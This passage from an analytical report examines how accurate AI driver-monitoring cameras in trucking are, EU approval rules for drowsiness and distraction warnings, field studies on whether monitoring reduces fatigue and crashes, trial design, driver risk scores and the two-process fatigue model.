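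The ruling is sealed, so outsiders cannot tell which objections the arbitrator accepted or how much of the money relates to the study. The arbitration also covered claims about access to Samsara's platform, and Samsara describes the dispute as one over breach of contract, fraud, unfair competition and false advertising. The corrective statement is about Motive's marketing and does not establish that the researchers recorded the alerts incorrectly. Camden and colleagues had written that they did not assess whether any camera's features were better than another's.

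### The 2025 test of Nauto's camera

The same institute later staged similar behaviours in a heavy truck to test a camera made by Nauto. *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) reports that the camera gave an alert in every trial of phone calls, texting, texting in the lap and driving without a seat belt, in 95% of rolling stops, and in half of the close-following trials. Alerts for phone use took less than five seconds on average. A sponsor, unnamed in the study's abstract, again chose the tasks.

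Nauto's perfect score on lap texting is far above the 53% that the best camera scored in 2023. But the tests took place more than a year apart and the newer one included no rival product, so they cannot show how Nauto compares with current cameras from Motive, Samsara or Lytx.

The Nauto camera did less well at warning of an imminent collision. The researchers tested this in a smaller vehicle, using an inflatable car and dummies of a pedestrian and a motorcycle. In daylight, the camera gave a warning in at least 80% of trials for every target. At night the rate was 50% or lower, and the camera never warned of a pedestrian when the driver was not texting. This failure matters a great deal to a company that delivers in towns after dark, and an overall average would have hidden it.

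This test also had one driver and one camera position per vehicle. The researchers measured alerts in the cab, alerts on the dashboard and time to alert. None of these measures shows how often the camera gives an alert when nothing is wrong.

### The EU test for drowsiness warnings

Carmakers selling in the European Union have to pass a formal test with a low pass mark. The European Commission's drowsiness regulation, 2021/1341, requires the system to warn a driver who reaches 8 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), which means sleepy and making some effort to stay awake. The system may also warn at 7. No machine can imitate a drowsy person well enough for a standard laboratory test, so the manufacturer runs its own trial with human participants, in a simulator or on a road with a safety backup.

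The trial needs at least ten participants who had no part in developing the system. Each must produce at least one event that the system either catches or misses. Ten events in total are enough, but a result based on so few is very uncertain. If a system caught five of ten independent events, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%.

The scoring rules favour the system in several ways. A warning counts as correct if the participant's rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher. The system gets a miss only if the rating rises to 8 or more without a warning and, normally, is still at least 8 at the next rating, about five minutes later. If the rating has dropped back to 7, even from 9, the manufacturer records a correct non-warning and documents the case as an outlier. If it has dropped below 7, the manufacturer excludes the data as unreliable.

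The manufacturer then calculates sensitivity for each person and averages the results. Suppose one participant has a single event, which the system detects, and another has four, of which it detects one. Their sensitivities are 100% and 25%, so the average is 62.5%, although the system detected only two of the five events. This method prevents one very sleepy participant from dominating the result, but it gives a single lucky detection a lot of weight.

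To pass, a system has to meet only one of two criteria:

- Its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% in a test on an open road.
- The lower bound of the 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. The regulation treats this as meaning that 95% of participants have a sensitivity above that level.

The Commission prefers the lower-bound criterion because it is meant to ensure that the system works about equally well for all drivers. But manufacturers may rely on the average alone, so a system that detected every event in five participants and none in the other five would average 50% and pass.

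Neither criterion limits false alarms. The regulation requires manufacturers to minimise errors but sets no maximum rate, so a system that warned everyone every few minutes could satisfy the formula. The results also exclude up to 30 minutes of the system's learning phase. The Commission says it chose a "realistic and attainable" standard because the technology was relatively immature. Such a standard is a reasonable way to introduce a new requirement, but it makes EU approval weak evidence of accuracy.

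Outside reviewers mainly check the manufacturer's work. A technical service, which carries out approval tests for the authorities, reviews the test report and may examine raw data. It also runs a demonstration using a procedure proposed by the manufacturer. Manufacturers can replace the KSS with EEG, PERCLOS or video ratings by at least three sleep experts if they show that the alternative is equivalent. The dispute over ground truth therefore affects approval too, because two approved systems may have been tested against different definitions of drowsiness.

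The regulation also requires the system to work, in normal operation, without biometric information about anyone in the vehicle, including facial recognition. The system may continuously record and retain only the data it needs to function. The driver may be allowed to silence the warnings but not to switch off the system. After a restart, a manufacturer may keep the warnings silenced until the driver's door has opened or the vehicle has been off for up to 15 minutes.

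### The EU test for distraction warnings

Distraction is easier to test because a person can look away on request. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023), which accompany what became Regulation 2023/2590, require a warning when the driver looks for too long into a low zone. This zone starts 30 degrees below eye level and includes the driver's lap, but excludes the windscreen, the windows and a 10-degree margin around them.

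The system has to warn the driver after 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and after 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. A car travelling at 49 km/h can therefore go about 80 metres before the warning is due, compared with about 49 metres at 50 km/h.

The timer measures one continuous look, so it misses repeated shorter ones. In the Virginia Tech texting trials, the driver looked down for 2.5 seconds, up for one second and then down again. A system that only met the legal minimum would not have to warn him, however long he continued. It also would not have to warn someone reading a phone held up in front of the windscreen, which is outside the low zone. Manufacturers may add warnings for these cases and for cognitive distraction, but the regulation does not require them to.

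In the approval test, a driver looks in turn at up to 14 places, including each knee, the glove box and the infotainment screen. The driver does this once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, on a track or in a simulation. If the system misses a look, the tester repeats that look up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats.

These retests are meant to allow for human error by the test driver, but they also make the test easier to pass. If a system misses one look in five at random, its chance of missing three in a row is 0.2³, or 0.8%. It therefore has a 99.2% chance of passing each check and about an 80% chance of passing all 28.

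The authorities' own test can consist entirely of looks by one driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, though manufacturers can choose to allow these features. Manufacturers must also submit evidence from repeated tests with people who represent part of the EU's driving population, and describe the conditions that make the system less accurate.

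The pass rule sets no limit on false alarms, although manufacturers must design the system to minimise them. Drivers also get more control than under the drowsiness rules, because the manufacturer must let them switch off either the warnings or the whole system, which comes back on the next time the vehicle starts. The UN regulation modelled on these rules probably has many of the same weaknesses.

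### Euro NCAP and the missing standard for aftermarket systems

Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol is more demanding than EU law in some respects, though it only contributes to a safety rating, so a carmaker can do badly on it and still sell the car. It covers repeated short glances as well as long ones, which addresses the texting pattern that the EU timer misses. Euro NCAP also expects systems to work for drivers who differ in age, skin tone and how wide their eyes open, and for drivers wearing glasses. EU law requires only a warning, but Euro NCAP also considers how the car responds, such as by making the forward-collision system more sensitive, as described earlier.

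Neither the EU approval tests nor Euro NCAP's ratings cover cameras that fleets add to existing trucks. Deans and colleagues found no other standard test for these aftermarket products, so fleets currently have to choose between vendor-funded tests and their own trials.

### Unequal errors across faces, eyes and eyewear

Published tests show little about which drivers a system fails. Camden and colleagues acknowledge that the driver-facing cameras might perform differently with people of other races and genders or in other clothing. The best available evidence covers the weaknesses described earlier with narrow eyes, sunglasses, older drivers and white eyebrows. It does not establish how large the differences are in products now on sale.

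False alarms and missed warnings have different consequences. A driver with narrow eyes may get repeated false alarms and an undeserved reputation for drowsiness. An older driver or one wearing sunglasses may get no warning when one is needed, and the fleet's records will then make that driver look unusually alert.

The EU distraction rules allow systems to warn some drivers later than others. Manufacturers can declare driver-related conditions that affect the system, and the warning may then come 1.5 seconds later. The rules do not list these conditions, but a manufacturer could presumably include glasses or a beard. At 50 km/h, a bearded driver might then travel about 69 metres before the warning, 20 metres farther than a clean-shaven driver.

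Averages can hide much larger differences between drivers. In a fleet of 100 drivers who all work the same hours, the illustrative device could still average one false alarm per 100 hours if 95 drivers got one every 200 hours and the other five got about one every 9.5 hours, or roughly one per shift. Those five would receive more than half of all the false alarms. If the company ranked drivers by alerts, they would come last because the device misreads their faces or glasses.

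### A trial that a buyer can run

A fleet can find out a good deal for itself before it lets a system affect anyone's job. A reasonable procedure has six steps.

1. Define the events before looking at any results. For example, a drowsiness event might be the eyes staying closed for at least two seconds while the truck is moving. Record the software version and every threshold, then trigger each alert on purpose in each vehicle. This quick check would have exposed the seat-belt alert that was not working in the Virginia Tech test.

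2. Run the system silently, with no alerts in the cab and no reports to managers. The EU drowsiness regulation recommends muting the warnings during validation because a warning can change the driver's state before the next rating. Tell drivers about the trial, and agree in advance who will step in if someone watching the footage sees a driver falling asleep.

3. Have people check the flagged clips without knowing which product flagged them. Report false alarms per 100 driving hours as well as precision. If there are too many clips to check, take a random sample, because a vendor's selection may leave out the embarrassing ones.

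4. Search for misses in footage that the software did not flag. With 1.3 events per 1,000 hours, a random 100 hours will probably contain none, so concentrate on the hours before dawn and the ends of long shifts. A second product in the same cabs also helps. If it catches 30 confirmed events and the first product caught 24 of those, the first product's sensitivity is about 80%. The true figure will be lower if both products tend to fail on the same drivers, such as those in sunglasses.

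5. Split the results by subgroup, including glasses, sunglasses, facial hair, eye shape, skin tone and age, and also by type of cab and time of day. Real events will be too few for most groups, so ask volunteers to stage phone use and long looks away in a parked vehicle or on a closed site. Thirty detections out of thirty still leave room for a true miss rate of about 10%, which means that a small trial can reveal only large differences.

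6. Repeat the staged checks after a software update, a change of threshold or a move of the camera. Ask the vendor to announce such changes in advance, because an update that reduces false alarms may do so by missing more real events, and the dashboard will show only that there are fewer alerts.

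## Finding out whether monitoring prevents crashes

An accurate detector may not prevent any crashes, because a driver can receive a correct warning and keep driving. Serious crashes are so rare that most studies count something else, which makes it difficult to find out whether monitoring works.

### Fewer alerts, fewer unsafe acts, fewer crashes

Alerts are the easiest outcome to count because the system records them automatically. Unsafe acts, such as speeding or nodding off, take more work to count because someone should confirm what the driver did. The buyer is paying to prevent crashes, but a truck can go for years without one.

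Alerts can become less frequent while the driving stays the same, for example after a software update or because drivers have learned to avoid movements that trigger false alarms. Unsafe acts can also become less frequent without reducing crashes, because the acts a system detects may not be the ones that cause crashes. Wearing a seat belt, for instance, makes a crash more survivable but does not prevent it. Drivers may also replace one risk with another, for example by starting a trip tired and trusting the alarm to warn them in time.

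The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates truck safety in the United States, sponsored a test of a monitor that used motion sensors and satellite positioning instead of video. According to *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (2016), speeding violations fell by 37% and seat-belt violations by 56% from the baseline to the first two weeks of feedback. Safety-critical events, which range from unintended lane drifts to crashes, did not fall.

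Hard braking is another popular measure with an uncertain link to crashes. NIOSH, the US government's institute for research on workplace safety, leaves open whether drivers who brake hard more often are more likely to crash.

### The Australian freight fleet

The best-known evidence that monitoring reduces fatigue comes from Fitzharris and colleagues (2017) at Monash University. They analysed data from 342 trucks that one Australian freight company ran with a Seeing Machines dashboard camera system between 2011 and 2015. The data cover 79.8 million kilometres and about 1.1 million hours.

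The company first ran the system in a silent period, when it recorded events but alerted nobody. Later, the system warned the driver with a sound or spoken message and four seconds of seat vibration. Finally, the vendor's review centre also notified the company's dispatchers, who could talk to the driver, recommend a break or send a replacement.

An event counted as fatigue only if the eyes were closed for at least 1.5 seconds. In every period, a trained reviewer at the vendor watched a three-second clip to confirm each event.

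| | Silent | Alarm to driver | Alarm plus company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed events per 1,000 driving hours | 56 | 17.9 | 1.3 |
| Trips with at least one event | 3.74% | 1.3% | 0.18% |
| Reduction from silent period, adjusted | – | 66% | 94% |

The last row comes from a statistical model that adjusts for hours driven and for repeated trips by the same truck, so it differs a little from the raw rates.

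These very large reductions were in eye closures, and the researchers had no data on crashes, near-crashes or lane departures. They say other research has firmly linked fatigue to crashes. That link makes a benefit likely, but it does not show that crashes fell by 94% or by any other amount.

The silent period included only 16 trucks, because the company fitted the rest of the fleet gradually. Fitzharris and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only those 16, which were present in all three periods. The reductions were slightly larger, at 69% and 97%. This is good evidence that the reductions did not come from later trucks having easier routes. It does not rule out the effects of other changes at the company over those years, because the 16 trucks went through them too.

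The company introduced new information on fatigue and health in 2011, as the silent period began, and later used the monitoring data to counsel drivers and adjust crews and rosters. It already had speed management, satellite tracking and driver education. The researchers argue that the reductions were in addition to any effect of measures in place during the silent period, but they concede that other changes in how the company managed drivers may have contributed.

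The researchers also did not know who was driving. Their model accounted for differences between trucks, and they suggest that using ordinary operating data is partly a strength because it shows what happens in a real fleet. But they cannot tell from these data whether drivers became less sleepy or whether sleepy drivers left the company or moved to other work.

Seeing Machines paid for the study and extracted the data, and its staff decided which events counted. Mike Lenné, a co-author, had joined the firm in 2014. The researchers reply that reviewers followed set rules, that customers could check the footage, and that a vendor which hid fatigue events would risk legal liability after a crash. Those are real restraints, but using reviewers who did not know which period a clip came from would have protected better against bias.

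An earlier study, *Real-time feedback reduces the incidence of fatigue events in heavy vehicle fleets* (Lenné and Fitzharris, 2016), found a similar result. It followed 49 trucks at three South African long-haul companies for five months, and fatigue events fell by 93% after a silent baseline. Seeing this in another country is useful, but the two studies used the same technology and shared two researchers. The drivers and their employers also began receiving alerts at the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of alerting drivers from the effect of alerting employers.

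### Why the gap between 66% and 94% matters

In the Australian fleet, the alarm alone accounted for about 70% of the total reduction. Involving the company then removed about five-sixths of the remaining events. Applying the adjusted figures to a rate of 56 events per 1,000 hours gives about 19 events with the alarm alone and three with the company also involved.

The share of trips with any event fell from 1.3% to 0.18%, and dispatchers taking tired drivers off the road cannot fully explain this drop. A dispatcher calls only after the driver's eyes have closed, so the call cannot prevent the first event of a trip. Something else must have changed before the trips or early in them. Drivers who knew that the company would hear about an event may have slept more or stopped sooner, and the company may have improved its rosters. Some drivers may also have found ways to avoid detection.

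The researchers had no record of what the company did after each call, so they could not test these explanations. They also question whether a fleet with a weaker safety culture would get the same result. A buyer should not expect a 94% reduction from a camera installed without a plan for responding, or from a factory-fitted system that warns only the driver.

### The randomised trial in the United States

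A US government trial tested what happens when alerts go only to the driver. In *The Drowsy Driver Warning System Field Operational Test*, Hanowski, Blanco and colleagues (2008) randomly assigned 103 truck drivers, 79 to receive alerts and 24 to a control group. The drivers used 46 trucks from three companies. An infrared camera unit on the dashboard estimated PERCLOS, but only in dim light and above a minimum speed. The unit stayed silent throughout the trial for the control group, and for an initial period for the other drivers.

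*Assessment of a Drowsy Driver Warning System for Heavy-Vehicle Drivers* (Blanco, Bocanegra and colleagues, 2009) reports a trial that covered 2.4 million miles. The analysis excluded one driver whose glasses interfered with the camera. The warning unit's recordings showed that PERCLOS, a measure of eye closure, was 1.44 percentage points lower once drivers received alerts than in their silent period. It was not significantly lower than in the control group. When researchers measured eye closure from video at random moments, by day as well as by night, they found no significant change.

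The alerts did not lead drivers to stop sooner. After a correct alert, drivers who could see it drove on for an average of 1 hour and 6 minutes before stopping for at least ten minutes. The same group had averaged 59 minutes when the unit was silent. In surveys, drivers said they often responded to alerts by talking on the phone or opening a window. Their average sleep time also did not increase by a statistically significant amount.

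Safety-critical events did not improve either. In conditions where the unit could work, the alert group's rate rose from 1.29 events per 100 hours in its silent period to 1.61 with alerts, while the control group's rate fell from 2.29 to 1.49. These differences were not statistically significant, and most of the events were minor conflicts. Only five of the 28 recorded crashes, which included any contact with an object, occurred in conditions where the unit could work, so the trial was far too small to detect an effect on crashes.

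Blanco and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the prototype improved safety overall. That conclusion is generous because it relies heavily on the unit's own PERCLOS readings. These rose when a driver checked the mirrors, so drivers who learned to avoid false alarms could have lowered them without becoming more alert. The researchers also suggest that some drivers may have pushed themselves further because they trusted the unit to tell them when to rest. Drivers with alerts had slightly more confirmed drowsiness events per week than the controls.

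The American unit was an early prototype, and only 4.69% of its alerts correctly identified drowsiness, so drivers had good reason to disregard it. This unreliability may explain the difference between the American and Australian results better than the employer's response does, because the Australian alarm had a large effect even before the company became involved. The American trial is therefore weak evidence against modern detectors, though it does show that an unreliable alarm achieves little on its own.

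In a smaller study, *Pilot Test of Fatigue Management Technologies* (Dinges, Maislin and colleagues, 2005), 38 truck drivers drove for two weeks without feedback and then two weeks with a drowsiness monitor, a lane tracker, a sleep-tracking watch and a steering aid. With feedback, drivers were less drowsy at night and kept their lane better, but their reaction tests suggested that responding to all this information took effort. Everyone received feedback second, there was no control group, and the researchers cannot say which of the four devices helped.

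### Whether warnings persuade drivers to rest

Drivers may disregard even a reasonably accurate warning because they want to arrive. In *In-vehicle Drowsy Driving Detection and Alerting*, Gaspar, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) recreated that pressure in a University of Iowa simulator. Their 72 participants, men aged 21 to 30, had been awake since at least 8 a.m. and began a 220-mile drive at 2 a.m. The researchers told them they would lose $85 if they left the road or crashed but could earn up to $50 for arriving early, though everyone actually received the same payment.

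One group of 24 had no warnings. The second had a lane-departure warning, and the third had that plus a drowsiness warning that showed a coffee-cup symbol, made a sound and suggested taking a break.

| | No warnings | Lane warning | Lane and drowsiness warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane departures per hour | 16.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| PERCLOS before a lane departure | 14.2% | 19.1% | 8.1% |
| Average number of breaks | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

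The combined warnings significantly reduced lane departures, but neither kind of warning significantly changed how often or when drivers took breaks. Gaspar and colleagues conclude that alerts can improve driving without changing a tired driver's decision to continue.

They also conclude that the lane warning alone did not reduce lane departures, but the evidence for that is weak. Its effect was nearly as large as that of the combined warnings, though only the combined effect passed the usual cut-off for statistical significance. The stronger evidence for the drowsiness warning is that drivers' eyes were more open before lane departures. All the participants were young men, and they were in no physical danger in the simulator, so truck drivers on real roads might respond differently.

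Other research also suggests that tired people are reluctant to stop. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Drowsiness and Decision Making* (2023) describes a simulated drive with a rest area about every 20 minutes. About half of the participants took no break. Land Line, a trucking magazine, reported that even when participants rated themselves extremely drowsy, they drove past the rest area more than 75% of the time.

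Stopping may not help for long, either. The University of Iowa (2025) reported on 90 people who drove a simulator overnight and could take breaks when they chose. The breaks improved their driving, but apparently only for a time. Chris Schwarz, one of the Iowa researchers, told AutoVision News that the best countermeasure is enough good sleep (*University of Iowa Research Sheds Light on Drowsy Driving*). Employers can set schedules that allow for that sleep, but a drowsiness alarm in the cab sounds only once the driver is already tired.

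### Video and coaching

Many fleets use cameras to coach drivers about risky behaviour, not only fatigue. FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010) tested this at two trucking companies. A recorder saved 12 seconds of video when a truck braked, swerved or jolted sharply. For the first four weeks, managers could not see the clips unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks, a light alerted drivers when the recorder had saved an event, and managers reviewed the more serious clips with them.

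Risky events per 10,000 miles fell by 38% at the long-haul company, from 1.9 to 1.2, and by 52% at the short-haul company, from 4.0 to 1.9. The most severe events also fell, by 59% and 44%, but there were too few for either result to be statistically significant.

The recorders captured three collisions in 454,000 miles before coaching and four in 1.79 million miles with it. The rate fell by two-thirds, from 6.6 to 2.2 collisions per million miles. But if coaching had no effect, a drop at least this large would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers recommended longer phases and a control group for future studies.

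NIOSH ran a larger study with a control group. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) compared warning lights in the cab with coaching by supervisors, using data from 315 vehicles at two companies over about two years. A CDC presentation describes the design at seven business sites with 152 recorders. All seven sites began with five months of silent recording. Two continued recording silently as controls, while the other five introduced warning lights and coaching. Three of those five used the lights alone for six months, then added coaching for another six.

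NIOSH concludes that monitoring can reduce risky driving when supervisors also use the videos to coach drivers. Andrew Miller, a Virginia Tech researcher, told Claims Journal (*Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half*, 2020) that later work at his institute supported this conclusion. He said that monitoring alone was not necessarily effective, but that behaviour changed when drivers were held accountable. This fits the Australian finding that the employer's involvement mattered.

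Results vary between companies, though. Heavy Duty Trucking reported on a Virginia Tech study of 354 drivers in seven fleets, in which safety improved in most cases. Severe events fell by 64% in one fleet and 37% in another. The variation may reflect how well managers coached drivers, but the fleets probably also differed in their routes and starting points.

### Recent crash figures

The largest recent claims of crash reductions come from vendors. Construction Equipment's *Study Shows Big Safety Gains With A.I., Dual Cameras* reported figures from Samsara, one of the camera makers in the Virginia Tech track test. Samsara customers with more than 175 vehicles that used its full set of cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching reduced their crash rate by 73% over 30 months, compared with 37% for all customers of that size.

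Trucknews' *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* added that, in the same analysis, harsh driving events fell by 69% and phone use by 96% over 30 months. If those figures are right, about a quarter of the crashes remained even though phone use almost disappeared, so a fleet should not assume that crashes have fallen as much as phone alerts.

Samsara's analysis at least measures crashes, and it covers a longer period than most academic studies. But the customers chose which products to use. A company that buys every feature and keeps it for 30 months may also be hiring better drivers, replacing old trucks and paying managers to coach. Those efforts could explain part of the gap between 73% and 37%.

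Work Truck (2002) reported that fleets using DriveCam's video recorder cut collision damage by 35% to 99% in a year. The study covered just over 100 vehicles, and such a wide range suggests the results for individual fleets depended on a few collisions.

In June 2026, ATRI was still seeking data for a study of driver-facing cameras that may provide more independent evidence. According to Carrier Atlas, participating fleets should expect to share crash data and camera logs from before and after installation. To show that the cameras caused any change, the study would also need to include similar fleets without them.

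### How a useless camera can appear to work

Suppose a company has 1,000 equally careful drivers, who each average 0.2 crashes a year. In a typical year they have 200 crashes, spread by chance among about 181 of them. The company fits cameras in those 181 drivers' trucks, and the cameras have no effect.

The next year, the 181 drivers have about 36 crashes between them, a fall of 82% that the vendor can present as a success. The other 819 drivers, who had no crashes in the first year, have about 164, so the company's total is still 200.

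This is regression to the mean. People selected for an unusually bad result tend to do better next time, even if nothing has changed. Real drivers do differ in skill and caution, so the false improvement would usually be smaller than 82%. The same happens to companies that buy cameras after a bad year.

Short follow-up makes it even harder to tell whether monitoring prevents crashes. In three months, the 181 drivers would together have nine crashes on average, but chance could easily produce anywhere from four to 15. Early results may also reflect the device's novelty. For example, the 37% fall in speeding in FMCSA's 2016 test was measured in the first two weeks of feedback, when drivers were probably most attentive to the device.

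Selection can also happen during a study. FMCSA's 2010 coaching study left 23 of its 100 drivers out of the analysis. Some had faulty recorders, but others quit or withdrew. If drivers who disliked coaching were more likely to leave, the results mainly describe drivers who were willing to accept it.

### The trial that would settle the matter

A convincing trial would put identical recording cameras in every truck and leave the alerts off for the first several months. The researchers would then randomly assign each depot a date to turn its alerts on. With 40 depots, for example, ten might start every three months. This staggered rollout gives every depot the alerts eventually, and the depots still waiting serve as controls. Any outside change, such as a new rule on electronic logs, affects both groups at once.

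It is better to randomize depots than drivers because drivers share trucks and talk to one another. Random assignment should also determine whether a depot gets alarms alone or alarms plus a response from the company. That would test the Australian explanation directly.

The main outcome should be crashes per million miles, with crashes counted from insurance or police records so that the count does not depend on the camera. The researchers should define which crashes count before the trial begins. They should also keep every depot in its randomly assigned group, even if managers ignore the alerts or drivers cover the cameras, because buyers will face those problems too.

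The number of crashes needed depends on the size of the effect. For two groups that drive equal distances, a standard approximation is:

crashes needed in the silent group = 7.85 × (1 + 1/R) ÷ (ln R)²

R is the crash rate with monitoring divided by the rate without it. The constant 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. The table assumes one serious crash per million miles without monitoring and 100,000 miles per truck per year.

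| True reduction in crashes | Crashes needed in silent group | Total miles, both groups | Trucks needed for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 98 million | 980 |
| 30% | 150 | 300 million | 3,000 |
| 20% | 355 | 710 million | 7,100 |
| 10% | 1,493 | 3 billion | 30,000 |

The Australian study covered about 50 million miles, roughly half of what a trial would need to detect even a 50% drop in crashes. The American trial covered 2.4 million. The required mileage is a minimum, because trucks at the same depot share roads, weather and managers, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated trucks. A staggered rollout may need still more miles, because the groups differ in size for most of the trial.

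A drowsiness monitor is especially hard to test because it can prevent only crashes that involve fatigue. If fatigue contributes to 20% of crashes and the monitor prevents half of those, the total falls by only 10%, and detecting that would take about 30,000 trucks. If the researchers counted only fatigue-related crashes, they would need about 4,900 trucks to detect the 50% reduction. Police can seldom identify such crashes, but the cameras in both groups would have filmed the driver, and assessors could judge from the footage whether fatigue contributed, without knowing whether the alerts were on.

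Some people will object to silent cameras that record drivers falling asleep while nobody intervenes. The best reply is that those drivers are no worse off than before the trial, and that nobody yet knows how many crashes the alerts prevent. The companies should still agree in advance on what to do if someone sees a dangerous clip, and tell the drivers the plan.

Few companies have enough trucks to run this trial alone, so several would have to pool their data, perhaps through an insurer. Under the same assumptions, a company with 200 trucks would have about 20 serious crashes a year, and a fall to 14 could easily be due to chance. The company would learn more by keeping the alerts off in a randomly chosen half of its trucks for a few months and comparing the number of confirmed unsafe acts in the two halves.

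## Predicting accidents from driver scores and sleep schedules

Prediction is meant to let a company act before a driver becomes drowsy or distracted. A risk score, which usually forecasts months ahead, can help the company decide whom to train, and a fatigue model can help it decide when each person should drive.

### What goes into a risk score

Most risk scores start with events per mile, such as speeding, hard braking, phone use and whatever the camera flags. Some add traffic fines and past crashes. The vendor gives each ingredient a weight and adds them up. The weights may come from expert judgement or from a statistical model fitted to past crashes, often of this form:

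ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × speeding + b₂ × hard braking + b₃ × phone use + …

Here p is the driver's chance of crashing during the period, and the b's are the weights. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best match the crashes in the data. If phone use has a weight of 0.7, each extra unit roughly doubles the odds of a crash. If experts choose the weights by judgement instead, the total can still be used to rank drivers, but it is not a probability.

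The ingredients of a driver score vary between products. Together for Safer Roads began its 2025 report, *Optimizing Fleets with Telematics*, by asking whether a harsh-braking event means the same thing on different vendors' platforms. Researchers also define hard braking differently. In *Predicting Performance and Safety Based on Driver Fatigue*, Mollicone (2017) counted braking that cut speed by more than 3 mph per second, then repeated the analysis at 5 mph per second. Several studies reviewed by Mehdizadeh, Cai and colleagues (2020) in *A Review of Data Analytic Applications in Road Traffic Safety. Part 1* used a threshold of about 6.7 mph per second. Slowing by 6 mph in one second therefore counts as hard braking under both of Mollicone's thresholds but not under the one used in those studies.

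In September 2026 ATRI published a ranking of the measures that trucking companies take from their vehicle data. Guthrie reports in *New ATRI research identifies key telematics performance measures for carriers* that the four most widely adopted safety measures were critical events, speeding, risky driving behaviour and hard braking. The ranking reflects what carriers find valuable, but a popular measure may not predict crashes.

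### How well risk scores predict crashes

Some of the boldest claims concern phone use. *A Data-Driven Action Plan for Safer Roads* (2025), by GHSA (an association of state road-safety offices) and the data company Cambridge Mobile Telematics, asserts that crashes can be predicted and prevented. According to GHSA's press release *Distracted Driving Raises Crash Risk by 240%* (2025), drivers who use their phones are 240% more likely to crash, or 3.4 times as likely. Even if that is right, most phone users will not crash in a given year. If 2% of other drivers crash, about 7% of phone users would.

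Fines are also associated with crashes. *Prevalence and factors associated with road traffic crashes among truck drivers*, a study in southeast Iran, found that 5.7% of drivers with no fines in the past year had crashed in the past three years, compared with 50% of those with more than six fines. The most-fined group made up about a tenth of the drivers and 17% of those who had crashed. These figures probably overstate how well fines would predict next year's crashes, because some of the crashes happened before the fines and a crash can itself lead to a fine.

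Hard braking has a weaker record. Mehdizadeh and colleagues' review concludes that researchers have not conclusively confirmed the link between crashes and safety-critical events, of which hard braking is the most commonly studied. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, goes further and argues that mixed collections of such events are not valid evidence about what causes serious crashes. He compares 915 events involving large trucks with a national study of crashes that killed or injured someone:

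| | Safety-critical events | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver took no evasive action | 1.5% | 43.8% |
| Truck hit, or would have hit, the vehicle in front | 43.1% | 12.3% |
| Truck driver mainly at fault | 80.9% | 55.3% |

The problem is clearest in the first row. A hard-braking sensor records drivers who noticed a danger and reacted, but in many serious crashes the truck driver never braked or swerved. Only one of the 915 events (about 0.1%) was mainly due to a truck driver falling asleep, compared with 3.8% in the crash study.

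Knipling accepts that we can learn something about individual drivers from these events. In a study of 100 cars, drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, with a correlation of 0.21. That correlation accounts for only about 4% of the variation between drivers, and most of the crashes were too minor for a police report. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence (2011) also grouped truck drivers by their number of safety-critical events per mile. This grouping identifies drivers with many events, but the company still needs crash records to find out whether those drivers also crash more.

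The best-known American safety score ranks trucking companies instead of drivers. The federal Safety Measurement System uses two years of roadside inspections and crash reports, weights violations by severity and age, and compares each company with similar ones. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that companies violated most of the rules too rarely for the violations to show a strong link with crash risk, and that most companies had too little inspection data for a reliable comparison. *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017), a National Academies review, judged the general approach defensible but found that much of the detail rested on expert opinion without enough testing against data. The shortage of data is worse for a driver score built from violations, because a single driver has far fewer inspections than a company.

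Vendors also point out that a few drivers account for much of the risk. Work Truck's *North America Fleet Collisions Drop 38.7%* (2026) reported that the vehicle-data company Geotab had found risk becoming concentrated in a small group. Some concentration is inevitable even if all drivers are equally careful. If 1,000 drivers have 30 crashes in a year, at most 3% of them account for every crash. A buyer needs to know whether the score can identify that 3% in advance.

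### How a fatigue model works

Most fatigue models build on the two-process model of sleep, which Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982. One process is sleep pressure (S), which rises while a person is awake and falls during sleep. The other is the body clock (C), which raises alertness by day and lowers it at night, regardless of how long the person has been awake.

In a standard version, S runs from 0 to 1 and follows two equations, where t is the number of hours since the person last woke up or fell asleep and S₀ is the pressure at that moment:

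awake: S = 1 − (1 − S₀) × e^(−t/18.2)

asleep: S = S₀ × e^(−t/4.2)

The constants 18.2 and 4.2 are in hours. Pressure drains much faster than it builds, which is why eight hours of sleep can make up for 16 hours awake. The body clock is roughly a wave that repeats every 24 hours:

C = A × cos(2π × (clock time − peak time) ÷ 24)

Fatigue is then S − C. In this example, A is 0.2 and the clock peaks at 17:00, so its low point is at 05:00.

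Suppose a driver who normally sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 gets up as usual, stays awake all day and drives from 22:00 to 06:00. Sleep pressure (S) is 0.09 on waking. By 05:00 the driver has been awake for 22 hours, so S = 1 − 0.91 × e^(−22/18.2) = 0.73. The last column shows the same shift after a nap from 18:00 to 21:00.

| Time | Sleep pressure | Body clock | Fatigue | Fatigue with nap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
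| 17:00 | 0.48 | +0.20 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 22:00 | 0.60 | +0.05 | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| 02:00 | 0.68 | −0.14 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 05:00 | 0.73 | −0.20 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 06:00 | 0.74 | −0.19 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

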